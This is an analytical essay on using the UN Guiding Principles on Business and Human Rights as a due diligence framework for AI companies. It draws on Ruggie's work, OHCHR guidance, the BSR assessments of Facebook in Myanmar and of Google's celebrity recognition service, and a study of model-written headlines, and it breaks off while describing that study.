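# The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights as a template for AI company due diligence

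## What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 short statements, each with a commentary, on what states and companies should do about business harm to people's rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor of international affairs, wrote them for the United Nations, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They apply to every company in every industry and do not mention artificial intelligence. But since 2018, researchers and UN bodies have proposed that AI companies examine and answer for their products by this standard instead of by ethics principles they write themselves.

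### How the text came about

The Guiding Principles followed a failed attempt to place human rights duties on companies directly under international law. In August 2003 a UN body of 26 independent experts approved a draft known as the Norms, which had 23 articles written in the language of a treaty. The duties were essentially those that states accept when they ratify a human rights treaty, and would have applied within a company's "sphere of influence", with outside monitoring and payments to victims. Ruggie (2017) recalls in *The Social Construction of the UN Guiding Principles* that human rights groups strongly supported the draft, business vehemently opposed it and no government championed it. In 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the body of governments to which the experts reported, found some useful ideas in the text but declared that it had no legal standing.

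The Commission then asked for an independent expert, and in July 2005 the Secretary-General appointed Ruggie, initially for two years, to identify and clarify existing standards. Ruggie used his first report, the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Interim report of the Special Representative of the Secretary-General* (2006), to criticize the Norms. Their drafters had presented them both as a restatement of existing law and as binding on companies. He argued that they could not be both, because existing international law did not bind companies directly, except perhaps for certain war crimes and crimes against humanity. He also objected to any scheme in which companies inherit a state's duties wherever the state fails to perform them, because companies are not democratic institutions and a government that can pass its duties to them has less reason to answer to its own citizens. His alternative,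 which he called "a principled form of pragmatism", combined a fixed commitment to stronger protection of rights with the freedom to choose whatever means make a difference in people's daily lives.

Ruggie took a pragmatic approach and consulted widely. He held 47 international meetings and visited business operations in more than 20 countries, and ten companies tested the due diligence provisions internally. In 2008 he made a single recommendation to the Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, that it support a framework of three pillars. First, states have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and the courts. Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Third, people whose rights a company has harmed need access to remedy, and states and companies each have to provide part of it. The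 Council unanimously welcomed the framework and asked for practical recommendations. In 2011 it unanimously endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles, the first time that it or the Commission had endorsed a set of standards that governments had not negotiated themselves.

The Guiding Principles deliberately assign states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility." The duty rests on treaties, while the responsibility rests on what Ruggie calls a social norm, a shared expectation about conduct, and holds whether or not the local government enforces its own laws. Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, states that the text creates no new obligations in international law. It is soft law, which means that states have endorsed it but it is not legally binding. Instruments of this kind have no body to oversee or enforce them, according to *Ten Years After* (2021), a retrospective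 article on the Guiding Principles. A company that ignores the second pillar therefore breaks no law by doing so, unless a national legislature has made the same conduct compulsory, as several have since done.

### From policy commitment to complaints

The Guiding Principles ask companies to respect all internationally recognised human rights, at a minimum those in the Universal Declaration, the two UN covenants of 1966 and the core labour conventions. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN interpretive guide on which Ruggie collaborated, explains that companies cannot offset harm to human rights with good works, as they might offset carbon emissions. Small companies are not exempt, although they may use simpler procedures if their potential harms are not severe.

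Principle 16 calls for a policy commitment, a public statement of what the company expects of its staff and business partners. Experts inform the statement, and the company's most senior level approves it. Under the commentary, staff incentives, purchasing and lobbying should all be consistent with the commitment.

Principle 17 introduces human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, reduces and accounts for its harm to people's rights. The name can mislead because it comes from takeovers, where a buyer inspects a firm's books to protect itself and stops when the deal closes. Human rights due diligence looks for risks to people and continues for as long as the activity does. Ruggie lets a company include the process in its ordinary risk management only if that system goes beyond material risks to the company itself. The United Nations guide also rules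 out weighing the cost of preventing a harm against the cost of being held to account for it, so a harm counts in full even if no court or newspaper will ever notice it.

Principles 18 to 21 set out the steps. The company first assesses its actual and potential adverse impacts, meaning anything that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. It identifies who an activity may affect, lists the relevant rights and projects how its own or its partners' conduct could harm those people. It consults them directly where possible and otherwise turns to independent experts or civil society groups. The company carries out this assessment before a new activity, a product launch or a major policy change, and repeats it at intervals. A human rights impact assessment, which studies one product, project or market, belongs to this step, so it is only part of due diligence.

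Under Principle 19, the company has to act on the findings and put someone with authority and a budget in charge of each problem. The United Nations guide observes that in a large firm, the people who assess harms seldom control the decisions that cause them. Under Principle 20, the company tracks whether its response worked, using indicators and the views of the people affected. Under Principle 21, it communicates what it has done in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate, and it reports formally where severe harm is a risk. These steps may help a company in court, but Ruggie warns against assuming that they automatically remove liability.

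Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. The remedy may be an apology, restitution, compensation or a guarantee against repetition. If a company cannot deal with all its impacts at once, it should address the most severe first, under Principle 24.

Companies should also run or join a complaint procedure that affected people can use directly (Principle 29). Principle 31 lists the criteria for an effective one. The people it is meant for must trust it, know about it and be able to use it without fear of reprisal. The stages and likely timing should be clear in advance. Complainants need reasonable access to information and advice, since the company usually has far more of both, and they should be told how their case is progressing. Outcomes must accord with human rights, and the company should learn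 from the pattern of complaints. An eighth criterion applies to procedures that companies help to run. These should involve dialogue with users about design and results, because a company cannot legitimately be both the subject of a complaint and its only judge. If dialogue fails, an independent third party should decide. The number of complaints is a poor measure of success, because a fall may mean either fewer harms or that people have given up on the procedure.

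### Cause, contribute, directly linked

The way a company is involved in a harm determines what it must do about it. The examples below come from the UN guide. The tests draw on advice that OHCHR, the UN human rights office, gave in June 2017 to BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending.

| Involvement | Test | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | A restaurant routinely discriminates against customers by race | Stop or prevent the harm; provide remedy |
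| Contribute | Its acts or omissions add to the harm, or make harm by another party more likely | A buyer changes an order at the last minute but keeps the deadline, and the supplier breaks labour standards to deliver | Stop its contribution; use leverage to reduce what remains; take part in remedy |
| Directly linked | It did neither, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | Medical institutions use scans to screen for female foetuses | Use leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; remedy is optional |

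Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of the party doing the harm. It may come from contract terms, how much of the other party's business the company provides, or joint pressure with competitors or regulators. A company with too little leverage should try to gain more. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. If it stays because the relationship is crucial, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and it should accept the consequences, including legal ones. A company that lacks leverage has fewer options, but OHCHR is clear that the company is still involved in the harm.

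The line between contributing to harm and being linked to it is disputed, and a good deal of money may depend on it, because only a company that has contributed owes remedy. In January 2017 the Thun Group of large banks, which included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, published a discussion paper on the question. The banks argued that a bank generally causes or contributes to harm only through its own activities, such as how it treats its staff. On that reading, a bank could only be linked to harm done by a borrower.

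Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the Guiding Principles gave no basis for this. He described a continuum on which a company's place depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known, and the quality of any steps it took to reduce the harm. He gave the example of a general corporate loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses. A bank that makes such a loan without deep inquiry and strict conditions is, in his view, "squarely in 'contribution' territory", even though the loan isn't for a particular prison.

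OHCHR took the same view a few months later and added that a company can move along the continuum. If a bank learns that it is linked to a harm and takes no reasonable steps over time, it may come to count as contributing, because its inaction helps the harm continue. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper* records that the banks agreed in June 2017 to clarify their statements and that a revised version appeared in December. BankTrack's *How banks contribute to human rights abuses* reports that the banks had shifted only slightly at the June meeting.

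Ruggie's argument is more convincing. In his 2011 commentary, a company's activities include omissions, and the guide's examples of contribution include harm that a supplier or a government commits. But a continuum has no clear boundary, and "should have known" is a matter of degree. OHCHR leaves disputed cases to dialogue or a complaint procedure. It also reads Principle 22 as applying only where the company recognises that it caused or contributed to the harm. A company that contests the allegation must cooperate in good faith with legitimate proceedings. It need not provide remedy until a court or another binding process obliges it to, so without such a process, the company makes the first decision on whether it owes remedy.

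### An invented example: the hiring tool

Suppose a developer licenses a general-purpose language model to a software firm. The firm uses it to build a hiring tool that scores recorded interviews, and an employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score. The tool marks down slow or halting speech and gaps in employment, so applicants who have speech impairments or have had long illnesses almost never pass.

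The employer causes the harm because it turned the applicants away. OHCHR gives discriminatory hiring as its example of a bank causing harm. Arguably the employer only contributed, because its conduct was not enough by itself and it might have hired some of these people without the scores. In either case, it should stop the automatic rejections, have people review the old applications, and apologise to or compensate applicants whose vacancy is no longer open. It should also press the software firm to repair the tool.

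The software firm contributes to the harm if it chose what the tool scores highly and never tested the tool on disabled applicants. It should have known of the risk, and its failure to test made the employer's discrimination easier. It has to correct or withdraw the scoring, which will probably mean warning its other customers, and it owes a share of the remedy. No formula sets that share, so the parties settle it in the remedy process, with a mediator or adjudicator if they cannot agree. The firm would probably be only linked to the harm if it had tested the tool, found the problem, warned the employer and required human review of low scores by contract, and the employer had then switched the review off. In that case, the firm would have a responsibility to use its contract as leverage.

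On the facts as first given, the developer is directly linked to the harm, because its model runs inside the tool and a direct link can extend beyond a company's immediate customer to that customer's own customers. The developer owes the applicants no remedy, but it should use what leverage it has by requiring testing in the licence terms, offering technical help and, as a last resort, ending the licence. If a disability organisation sent it evidence of the rejections and it had still done nothing a year later, it would have moved closer to contributing to the harm. If it had advertised the model for ranking job applicants without testing it for that use, it would have been contributing from the start.

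These classifications rest on an analogy between AI developers and banks, since OHCHR wrote its tests for banks and only later set up the B-Tech Project to work out what the Guiding Principles mean for technology companies. The analogy may understate the developer's role in the harm, because a lender supplies money that the borrower decides how to use, whereas the model's output is part of the decision that harms the applicant.

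### Why severity comes before likelihood

The severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects, and how fully those people can be restored to their situation before the harm. Compensation counts towards the third factor only to the extent that it restores them. One factor can be enough to make a harm severe.

Suppose the software firm is preparing a new version of its tool and finds two risks, again with invented numbers. The tool has an 80% chance of keeping the interview recordings of 1,000 applicants for a month longer than promised, which would intrude on their privacy. A change to the scoring has a 5% chance of shutting 4,000 applicants with speech impairments out of jobs they could have done. A conventional risk register multiplies likelihood by size. This gives 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 people for the recordings and 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 for the scoring, so the recordings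 rank first.

Principle 24 reverses the order. Exclusion from work is graver than late deletion, would affect more people, and is harder to undo, since the firm can still delete a recording but an employer cannot easily reopen a job it has filled. The United Nations guide states explicitly that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority. Likelihood still plays a minor role in the order in some circumstances, presumably when harms are similarly severe. The firm still needs to address the recordings, because the ranking only determines what it does first.

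The method is less decisive when the components conflict. If 500,000 recordings were at stake, the privacy risk would affect far more people but the scoring risk would still be graver, and the Guiding Principles provide no way to weigh the number of people against the gravity of the harm. They do give precedence to harms that delay would make irreversible, which again favours fixing the scoring first. Beyond that, the guide advises asking the people whose rights are at risk. It also sets no probability below which a risk is too unlikely to matter.

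## The case for human rights law over ethics principles in AI

In 2018 most companies and governments treated the social effects of AI as a question of ethics. Microsoft promised that its AI work would follow principles such as fairness, inclusiveness and transparency, and IBM made a similar commitment. An Oxford Internet Institute study, cited by Van Veen and Cath (2018) in *Artificial Intelligence*, found no reference to the human rights framework in AI strategies from the White House, the European Parliament and the UK House of Commons.

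### Latonero's argument

Mark Latonero, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, held a workshop on AI and human rights in April 2018 and published a report that October. Latonero (2018), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, proposed human rights as a "North Star" for developing and governing AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments have already agreed on texts that define human rights.
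2. Institutions exist that monitor these rights and provide remedies.
3. The Guiding Principles give companies a procedure for examining their own effects on rights.
4. Ethics principles lack all of these.
5. Therefore AI companies should assess their products against human rights, and not only against values they have chosen themselves.

Latonero starts from the premise that AI should at least avoid harming fundamental human values. Human rights define those values the same way in every country. Latonero's report applies these rights to five areas (nondiscrimination, equality, political participation, privacy and freedom of expression) and recommends human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system.

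Van Veen and Cath, who wrote after considering the same questions at Latonero's workshop, draw the sharpest contrast between human rights and ethics. They argue that "fairness" has no widely agreed meaning and that nobody outside the company decides whether it has been unfair or what the consequences should be. Microsoft had proposed that an internal committee of senior officials oversee its principles, but Van Veen and Cath considered this a weak substitute for outside scrutiny.

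In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2019), Eileen Donahoe, a former US ambassador to the Human Rights Council, and Megan MacDuffee Metzger credit the human rights framework with four advantages. It makes the effect on people the test of a technology, covers most of the concerns AI raises, divides responsibility between governments and companies, and rests on broad international agreement. They support the claim about coverage by going through the Universal Declaration article by article. For example, Article 2, on equal protection, covers biased data, and Article 12 covers the loss of privacy. Articles 8 to 11, on remedy and due process, apply when an official relies on a decision that nobody can explain. Articles 23 and 25, on work and living standards, bear on jobs lost to automation.

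They also argue, though Latonero's summary does not, that if governments negotiated a new framework for AI today, it would probably protect less than the existing one because authoritarian states would help shape it. This is a good reason to keep the old texts even if someone could write better ones, but a weaker reason to think they are sufficient. Latonero concedes in the executive summary that human rights cannot address every present and future concern about AI.

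*Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (2018), a report from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also drew on the Guiding Principles for a way to identify, reduce and remedy AI's risks to rights. The proposal had several advocates within a year, but its premises are open to different objections.

### Are rights precise enough to guide design?

The Universal Declaration does not specify what threshold an engineer should choose for a hiring tool. Latonero accepts that human rights were not written as technical specifications, and asks lawyers, social scientists and engineers to translate them together. Lane, in *Clarifying Human Rights Standards Through Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, compares international, regional and national initiatives and finds that many of them make the law more certain. She still considers further clarification badly needed, above all on the responsibilities of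 private companies that develop AI.

Van Veen and Cath reply that rights are at least clearer than ethics principles, because courts and other bodies have spent decades deciding what counts as a violation. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, take a more useful version of this reply from legal scholars. A technical test can reveal a statistical bias, and human rights law then helps establish whether that bias is unlawful and so counts as harm.

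In the hiring example, engineers can measure how often applicants with speech impairments pass compared with everyone else, but the firm cannot tell from that measurement alone whether the gap is acceptable. Under disability rights, the firm must ask whether the job requires fluent speech and whether the employer could have assessed these applicants in another way. A conscientious firm might ask the same questions under a principle of "fairness", but the principle would not oblige it to do so.

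The reply succeeds as a comparison with ethics, but knowing the right question does not provide a method for answering it. Latonero and Agarwal point out that practitioners developed impact assessments over decades in industries such as mining and garment manufacturing, and that little standard method or expertise exists for AI. Rights also conflict. A platform that removes more abuse may protect some users' safety while restricting others' freedom of expression, and Latonero leaves the handling of such trade-offs to further research.

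Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, in 2023, Kate Jones argues that ethics and human rights are complementary and that neither can replace the other. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) likewise present human rights as a starting point for responsible AI research as well as a legal framework. These positions fit the evidence better than choosing one over the other. A company can treat rights as a minimum that it may not trade away, and use ethical reasoning to help with the choices that minimum leaves open.

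### Harms that no single person can see

Human rights belong to individuals, and the Guiding Principles define adverse impacts by their effects on individuals. Some effects of AI are hard to describe this way. A recommendation system may change what millions of people read without much affecting any one of them. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights Legal Framework* (2022) argues that the problem lies in the foundations of the rights framework and goes beyond infringements of particular rights such as privacy. According to Digital Watch's summary, *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*, panellists at an Internet Governance Forum session also doubted that rights frameworks alone could capture every effect on society.

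The objection is partly wrong about the law. Human rights treaties protect members of particular groups, including migrant workers, children and people with disabilities. Rights to association and political participation concern things people do together. Under the Guiding Principles, severity also depends on the number of people affected, so a small intrusion on a very large population can still matter.

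Harm that accumulates across employers is a harder problem. Suppose that 200 employers use the same faulty hiring tool and each wrongly rejects five applicants with speech impairments a year. An employer that assesses its own impact finds five people and may assume they can apply elsewhere, but the other employers use the same tool. Together they make 1,000 wrongful rejections a year, and some of the applicants may be shut out of a whole occupation. This is far more serious than one failed application, but no employer's assessment includes it.

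The firm that supplies all 200 employers is in the best position to see it. This is a reason to apply due diligence to suppliers and developers as well as deployers, and to make them share what they know. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) similarly recommends that businesses collaborate. Many buy AI from the same developers, so they can detect risks sooner by sharing information and press a developer harder by acting together.

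Due diligence can therefore address cumulative harm that consists of many injuries to identifiable people. It works less well for harms such as a gradual loss of trust in news, where no group of victims stands out and no company's share of the harm is clear. A company could consult the public about such a harm, but the categories of causing, contributing to and being directly linked to harm would be of little help in deciding what it owed.

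### Whether soft law is any better than ethics

The Guiding Principles are soft law, so the complaint that nobody enforces ethics principles seems to apply to them as well.

Van Veen and Cath add that human rights violators face pressure from damage to their reputation and from a worldwide network of UN bodies, courts, national institutions and campaign groups where people can raise disputes. But governments designed much of this network to deal with states. The European Court of Human Rights, for instance, hears cases against governments, so a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool could not sue a private employer there. The claim that rights come with institutions and remedies is much truer of human rights law as a whole than of the Guiding Principles. Latonero himself asks the UN to examine whether its systems of monitoring and redress are adequate for AI.

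The Working Group's evidence on remedy is also discouraging. People cannot complain about an AI system if they don't know a company has used it on them, and those who do know have difficulty documenting the harm. Existing complaint bodies often lack money and powers. The Working Group recommends that states shift the burden of proof for AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities. This would help the rejected applicant considerably, but only legislation or courts can make the change.

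The Guiding Principles still have an advantage because of who wrote them. Microsoft can redefine its own principle of fairness but not the right to privacy. Outsiders can therefore judge a company by a text that it did not write and that also applies to its competitors. Donahoe and Metzger criticize ethics statements for having no authority over companies that did not help draft them. The Working Group counts more than 50 AI governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety principles.

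That advantage does not guarantee that companies will behave differently. Three years after Latonero's original proposal, Latonero and Agarwal ask whether impact assessments could themselves become "ethics washing", a display of due diligence that shields a company from criticism. They conclude that a mix of voluntary action and compulsory measures may be necessary. This substantially qualifies the original argument, because part of the case for the Guiding Principles then depends on how legislators might use them rather than on the Principles as they stand.

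### Catastrophic risk

Advocates of a rights-based approach have often set aside the possibility that advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control. Donahoe and Metzger attribute such fears to artificial general intelligence, which did not exist in 2019 and might never exist. Global Partners Digital's *What would a human rights-based approach to AI governance look like?* (2023) contrasts "apocalyptic framings" with harms that are happening now. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* goes further, arguing that "science fiction risks that will never materialize" distract regulators from surveillance and online abuse.

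The worry about attention is reasonable, but the claim that these risks will never materialise is a forecast about technology, which human rights law does not support. If anything, the Guiding Principles favour taking the risks seriously, because they put severity before likelihood. A developer could not dismiss the risk of a catastrophe that killed millions merely by calling it unlikely.

Anthony Barrett and colleagues showed in 2022 that one procedure can address both catastrophic risk and human rights. Their guidance on high-consequence AI risk, intended for the US government's voluntary AI risk management framework, incorporates the Guiding Principles. They ask developers to consider catastrophic risk factors in their impact assessments and also to identify and reduce harm to human rights.

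The Working Group's 2025 report has a much narrower scope. It deals mainly with "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform specific tasks, and with states and businesses that buy AI without developing it. It does not directly cover development, although the Working Group notes that human rights responsibilities apply at every stage. This scope is understandable in a report on procurement, but it offers almost nothing to a company deciding whether to train a more capable general-purpose model, even though general-purpose models were already very widely used by 2025.

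Parts of the template would also fit catastrophic risk badly. A company can consult applicants who might lose jobs, but it is unclear whom it should consult about a danger to everyone. Remedy means little if harm on that scale is irreversible, so the company would have to rely almost entirely on prevention. The Guiding Principles also contain no method for estimating the chance of an event without precedent. *Implementing human rights due diligence*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, presents a paper by the consultancy BSR that proposes new methods for uncertain future impacts, which suggests that practitioners had noticed the gap. Rights language can accommodate catastrophic risk, but the technical methods for assessing it have to come from elsewhere.

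### How UN bodies took up the proposal

According to the campaign group Privacy International, OHCHR launched the B-Tech Project in 2019. OHCHR intends it to guide both states and technology companies. The project began with a series of foundational papers meant to start discussion among companies, investors, governments and civil society.

OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021) is about preventing companies from building risks to rights into the way they make money, which goes beyond the risks of individual products. A firm that earns its income from targeted advertising, for instance, has a reason to collect personal data even if its engineers make a particular product safer. At the Human Rights Council's request, OHCHR (2022) examined how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies in general.

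The UN B-Tech Project then turned to generative AI, publishing a foundational paper and a supplementary taxonomy of harms. It wrote the taxonomy to demonstrate that the most significant harms to people from generative AI are impacts on internationally agreed rights. The taxonomy gives companies a common list to check against, but it cannot settle the earlier objection about collective harm, because a list organised by rights has no natural place for a harm that falls under none of them.

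Governments meanwhile gave the Guiding Principles political support in general texts on digital technology. A 2023 United Nations resolution encouraged states and businesses, including technology companies, to implement them. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024, UN member states "call on" the private sector to apply them. This wording is slightly firmer, but it is still a request, and governments did not commit in that sentence to making due diligence compulsory.

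The Working Group's 2025 report to the Human Rights Council excluded AI development. OHCHR's report to the Council that year, A/HRC/59/32, partly fills this gap by covering companies that design, develop and use AI. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, it recommends due diligence throughout the life of a system and effective complaint procedures. It also draws attention to the often exploited workers who label and prepare data for AI, and recommends that investors give priority to companies that respect human rights.

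The Working Group's report, A/HRC/59/53, draws on more than 75 submissions and on consultations with states, businesses, unions and civil society. The Working Group recommends that buyers of AI go beyond accepting a vendor's assurances by listing every AI system in their business, identifying the people at greatest risk, and using purchasing contracts to obtain documentation about how a system works. Where the risk to rights is high, it wants transparency about algorithms to take precedence over trade secrets. It also warns companies that using AI to screen their suppliers for abuses does not relieve them of their own responsibility.

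The most important addition in the Working Group's report is a set of proposed prohibitions. The Working Group considers some uses of AI fundamentally incompatible with human rights, and lists remote real-time facial recognition, mass surveillance, predictive policing and social scoring. Without such prohibitions, due diligence might become a routine in which a company documents a harmful product, adds some safeguards and sells it anyway. The Working Group asks states to agree on red lines and to prohibit systems that cannot comply with human rights standards, though its report cannot impose a ban.

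OHCHR's June 2026 report addresses the duties of states. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that OHCHR wants due diligence to be continuous and able to detect collective, group-based and cumulative harms. This answers the objection about individual rights more directly than the earlier texts do, at least in stating what an assessment should cover. OHCHR asks states to regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, and to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use. It also says that regulators in higher-risk areas should have powers to investigate and enforce, and that states should not deploy a system in areas such as policing, migration, welfare or the military if they cannot effectively reduce its risks.

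The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* adds that OHCHR wants due diligence to capture the indirect and cumulative effects of several AI agents, and wants states to remove excessive trade secret claims that obstruct access to justice. Both requests are demanding, and although a court can order a company to disclose a document, the company may not know how its own system will behave when it interacts with other systems.

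Digital Watch's *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred digital governance at GANHRI conference* reports that in the same year Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged national human rights institutions to advocate compulsory due diligence in the design, development and deployment of AI. UN officials have come close to accepting the objection about soft law, since they still use the Guiding Principles as the procedure but increasingly ask governments to make due diligence legally binding.

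### The OECD's six steps

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published due diligence guidance for AI in February 2026. The six steps in the guidance follow the OECD's general method for business and correspond closely to the Guiding Principles.

| OECD step | Corresponding Guiding Principle |
|---|---|
| Build responsible conduct into policies and management | 16, policy commitment |
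| Identify and assess adverse impacts | 18, assessment |
| Stop, prevent and reduce them | 19, acting on the findings |
| Track implementation and results | 20, tracking |
| Communicate how the company has dealt with them | 21, communication |
| Provide or cooperate in remedy where appropriate | 22, remedy |

The main structural difference is that the OECD counts remedy as a step of due diligence, whereas the Guiding Principles treat it separately. OECD due diligence also covers subjects beyond human rights, such as the environment and bribery. A company that already follows the Guiding Principles would therefore not need a second system for AI, though it would have to examine more kinds of harm. Under the OECD's wider guidelines for multinational companies, government offices called national contact points hear complaints about companies. They can offer mediation and publish their conclusions,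 but they cannot order compensation.

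## What companies have done without legal compulsion

Facebook and Google each paid the consultancy BSR for a human rights impact assessment before any law required one. The two cases show how much the timing of an assessment matters, because BSR assessed Facebook's impact in a country years after the company had entered it, but assessed Google's product while engineers were still building it.

### Facebook in Myanmar

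In 2017 Myanmar's military burned the villages of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 650,000 of them out of the country. By then Facebook was the main source of news for a population that had hardly used the internet before 2013. Officials, soldiers and Buddhist monks used Facebook to spread invented stories about the Rohingya. Latonero and Agarwal recount that civil society leaders from Myanmar travelled to Facebook's headquarters in California several times between 2015 and 2017 to warn the company.

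Facebook then commissioned BSR, which worked on the assessment from May to September 2018. Facebook paid for it, but BSR kept editorial control. Its staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees. Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook ordered the study after UN investigators had found genocide, but BSR started in May and the investigators did not report until August and September. The study was still far too late to prevent the expulsions.

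BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) ranks threats to life and safety first among the harms it lists. Only some of Facebook's 20 million users in Myanmar faced these threats, but their lives were at stake, and deleting a post could not undo an attack. BSR thought further hate speech was highly likely, especially around the 2020 election. The people it interviewed mostly accepted Facebook's content rules but complained that the company enforced them badly.

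BSR concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to the incitement but did not cause or contribute to it, because the users who posted it were breaking Facebook's rules. It found that Facebook did contribute to violations of freedom of expression by mistakenly removing legitimate posts. Latonero and Agarwal overlook this when they write that BSR found no contribution to any harm. Because a direct link alone creates no duty to provide remedy, the two findings together oddly imply that Facebook would owe a remedy to a user whose post it had wrongly deleted but not to a family attacked after incitement on its platform.

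Ruggie (2018) responded in *Facebook in the Rest of the World* ten days after Facebook released the assessment. He accepted that a company might unwittingly get even a grave case wrong once or twice, but argued that persistent refusal to make substantial changes "makes the attribution of 'contribution' inescapable". BSR's own evidence that civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012 supports him. Users broke the rules by writing the posts, but that does not rule out that Facebook's failure to act over several years also made a difference.

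Latonero and Agarwal's main criticism is that BSR did not examine the News Feed algorithm, which decides which posts each user sees. The algorithm favours posts likely to attract comments and shares, which can amplify sensational falsehoods. BSR describes the feed as algorithmically ranked but does not assess what the ranking did in Myanmar. Latonero and Agarwal also argue that BSR should have started from the decades of state persecution of the Rohingya, which it left out. In their view, this omission shifted responsibility away from Facebook's decision to operate in Myanmar with an unchanged product and onto the country's people and politics.

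*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises BSR for looking mainly to the future. The Guiding Principles ask a company to "identify and assess" its impacts, whereas BSR set out to "identify and prioritize" them. The commentary is wrong that BSR ignored the category of direct links, but right about the focus. BSR states that its priorities and recommendations concern the future, and that its study was neither an audit nor an investigation of past violations. Facebook therefore received a long list of recommendations without an account of what it might owe for past harm.

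Facebook's own response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), reports that the company had hired 99 Burmese-speaking content reviewers and begun removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. Its systems and staff found 63% of these before anyone complained, up from 13% at the end of 2017. That percentage covers only the posts Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how much hate speech remained.

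It is also hard to credit the assessment with these changes. Facebook had promised to provide the reviewers earlier in the year, and had more than 60 Myanmar-focused staff when BSR was writing. It had banned 20 military individuals and organisations, including the army chief, in August, when the UN investigators published their first findings. BSR recommended a separate human rights policy, but Facebook would say only that it was looking into the idea. It adopted one in March 2021. In 2020 it began giving UN investigators data it had preserved from accounts it removed, which may help prosecute the perpetrators but does not compensate anyone.

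### Google's celebrity recognition service

Google's product was much narrower. It lets film, television and sports companies search their footage for famous people, frame by frame, using a database of licensed images. Google commissioned an assessment from BSR while the service was in development, and published a summary when it announced the product in October 2019.

According to BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), the main difficulty was deciding who counts as a celebrity. A loose definition could include children, or people who had never sought attention. Famous people can also be vulnerable, for instance if they belong to a persecuted minority or consented to the use of their image without understanding what they were agreeing to. BSR considered mainstream films much less risky than news, user-generated video or security camera footage.

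| BSR's recommendation | What Google said it would do |
|---|---|
| Limit the content customers may search | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use |
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting media attention |
| Let celebrities opt out | Remove people from the database on request |
| Choose customers carefully | Accept only entertainment, media and sports companies that declare a permitted use |
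| Seek regular feedback from customers, and train them | No specific commitment in the summary |

The first four commitments changed what Google would sell and to whom, which is more than BSR achieved on Facebook's News Feed. Restricting a service with no customers is far easier than restricting one that 20 million people rely on. Google may also have had other reasons for caution. According to the ACLU of Northern California, a coalition of 70 civil rights and civil liberties groups had been pressing technology companies over the sale of face recognition to governments.

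The assessment also had gaps. BSR did not review data on the service's accuracy, which Google examined separately. BSR warned that such a product might recognise people of some races better than others, but readers cannot tell from its summary whether this one did. The opt-out is also weaker than the informed consent BSR recommended, because it depends on people discovering that they are in a database. BSR admitted that Google could see little of what customers did with the service, so the restrictions would be hard to enforce.

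This assessment has drawn little public criticism compared with the Myanmar study, but Latonero and Agarwal's general argument still applies to it. A single assessment before launch cannot anticipate how new data and uses will change a system, so the company has to repeat the assessment. BSR called Google's approach best practice, but it had taken part in the process it was judging, and most of the measures it praised were still intentions.

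### Testing what a model produces

Neither study measured the behaviour of an algorithm. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, proposed a way to do this for language models, using likelihood and the Guiding Principles' factors of severity. The evaluator starts with a real use of the model and picks a task in which its output could affect someone's rights. The evaluator then designs measures of how harmful a bad output is, which groups it affects and how often it occurs. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results separately for each right, without adding them into a single score. The evaluator waits until this last stage to consider whether the harm can be undone, because that depends on the organisation using the model and not on the output.

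The researchers tried the method on news headlines. In a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected 14 news articles about the claim and asked five models to write headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instruction. They then sorted the headlines by whether they stated that the claim was false, only implied that it was false, or did neither.

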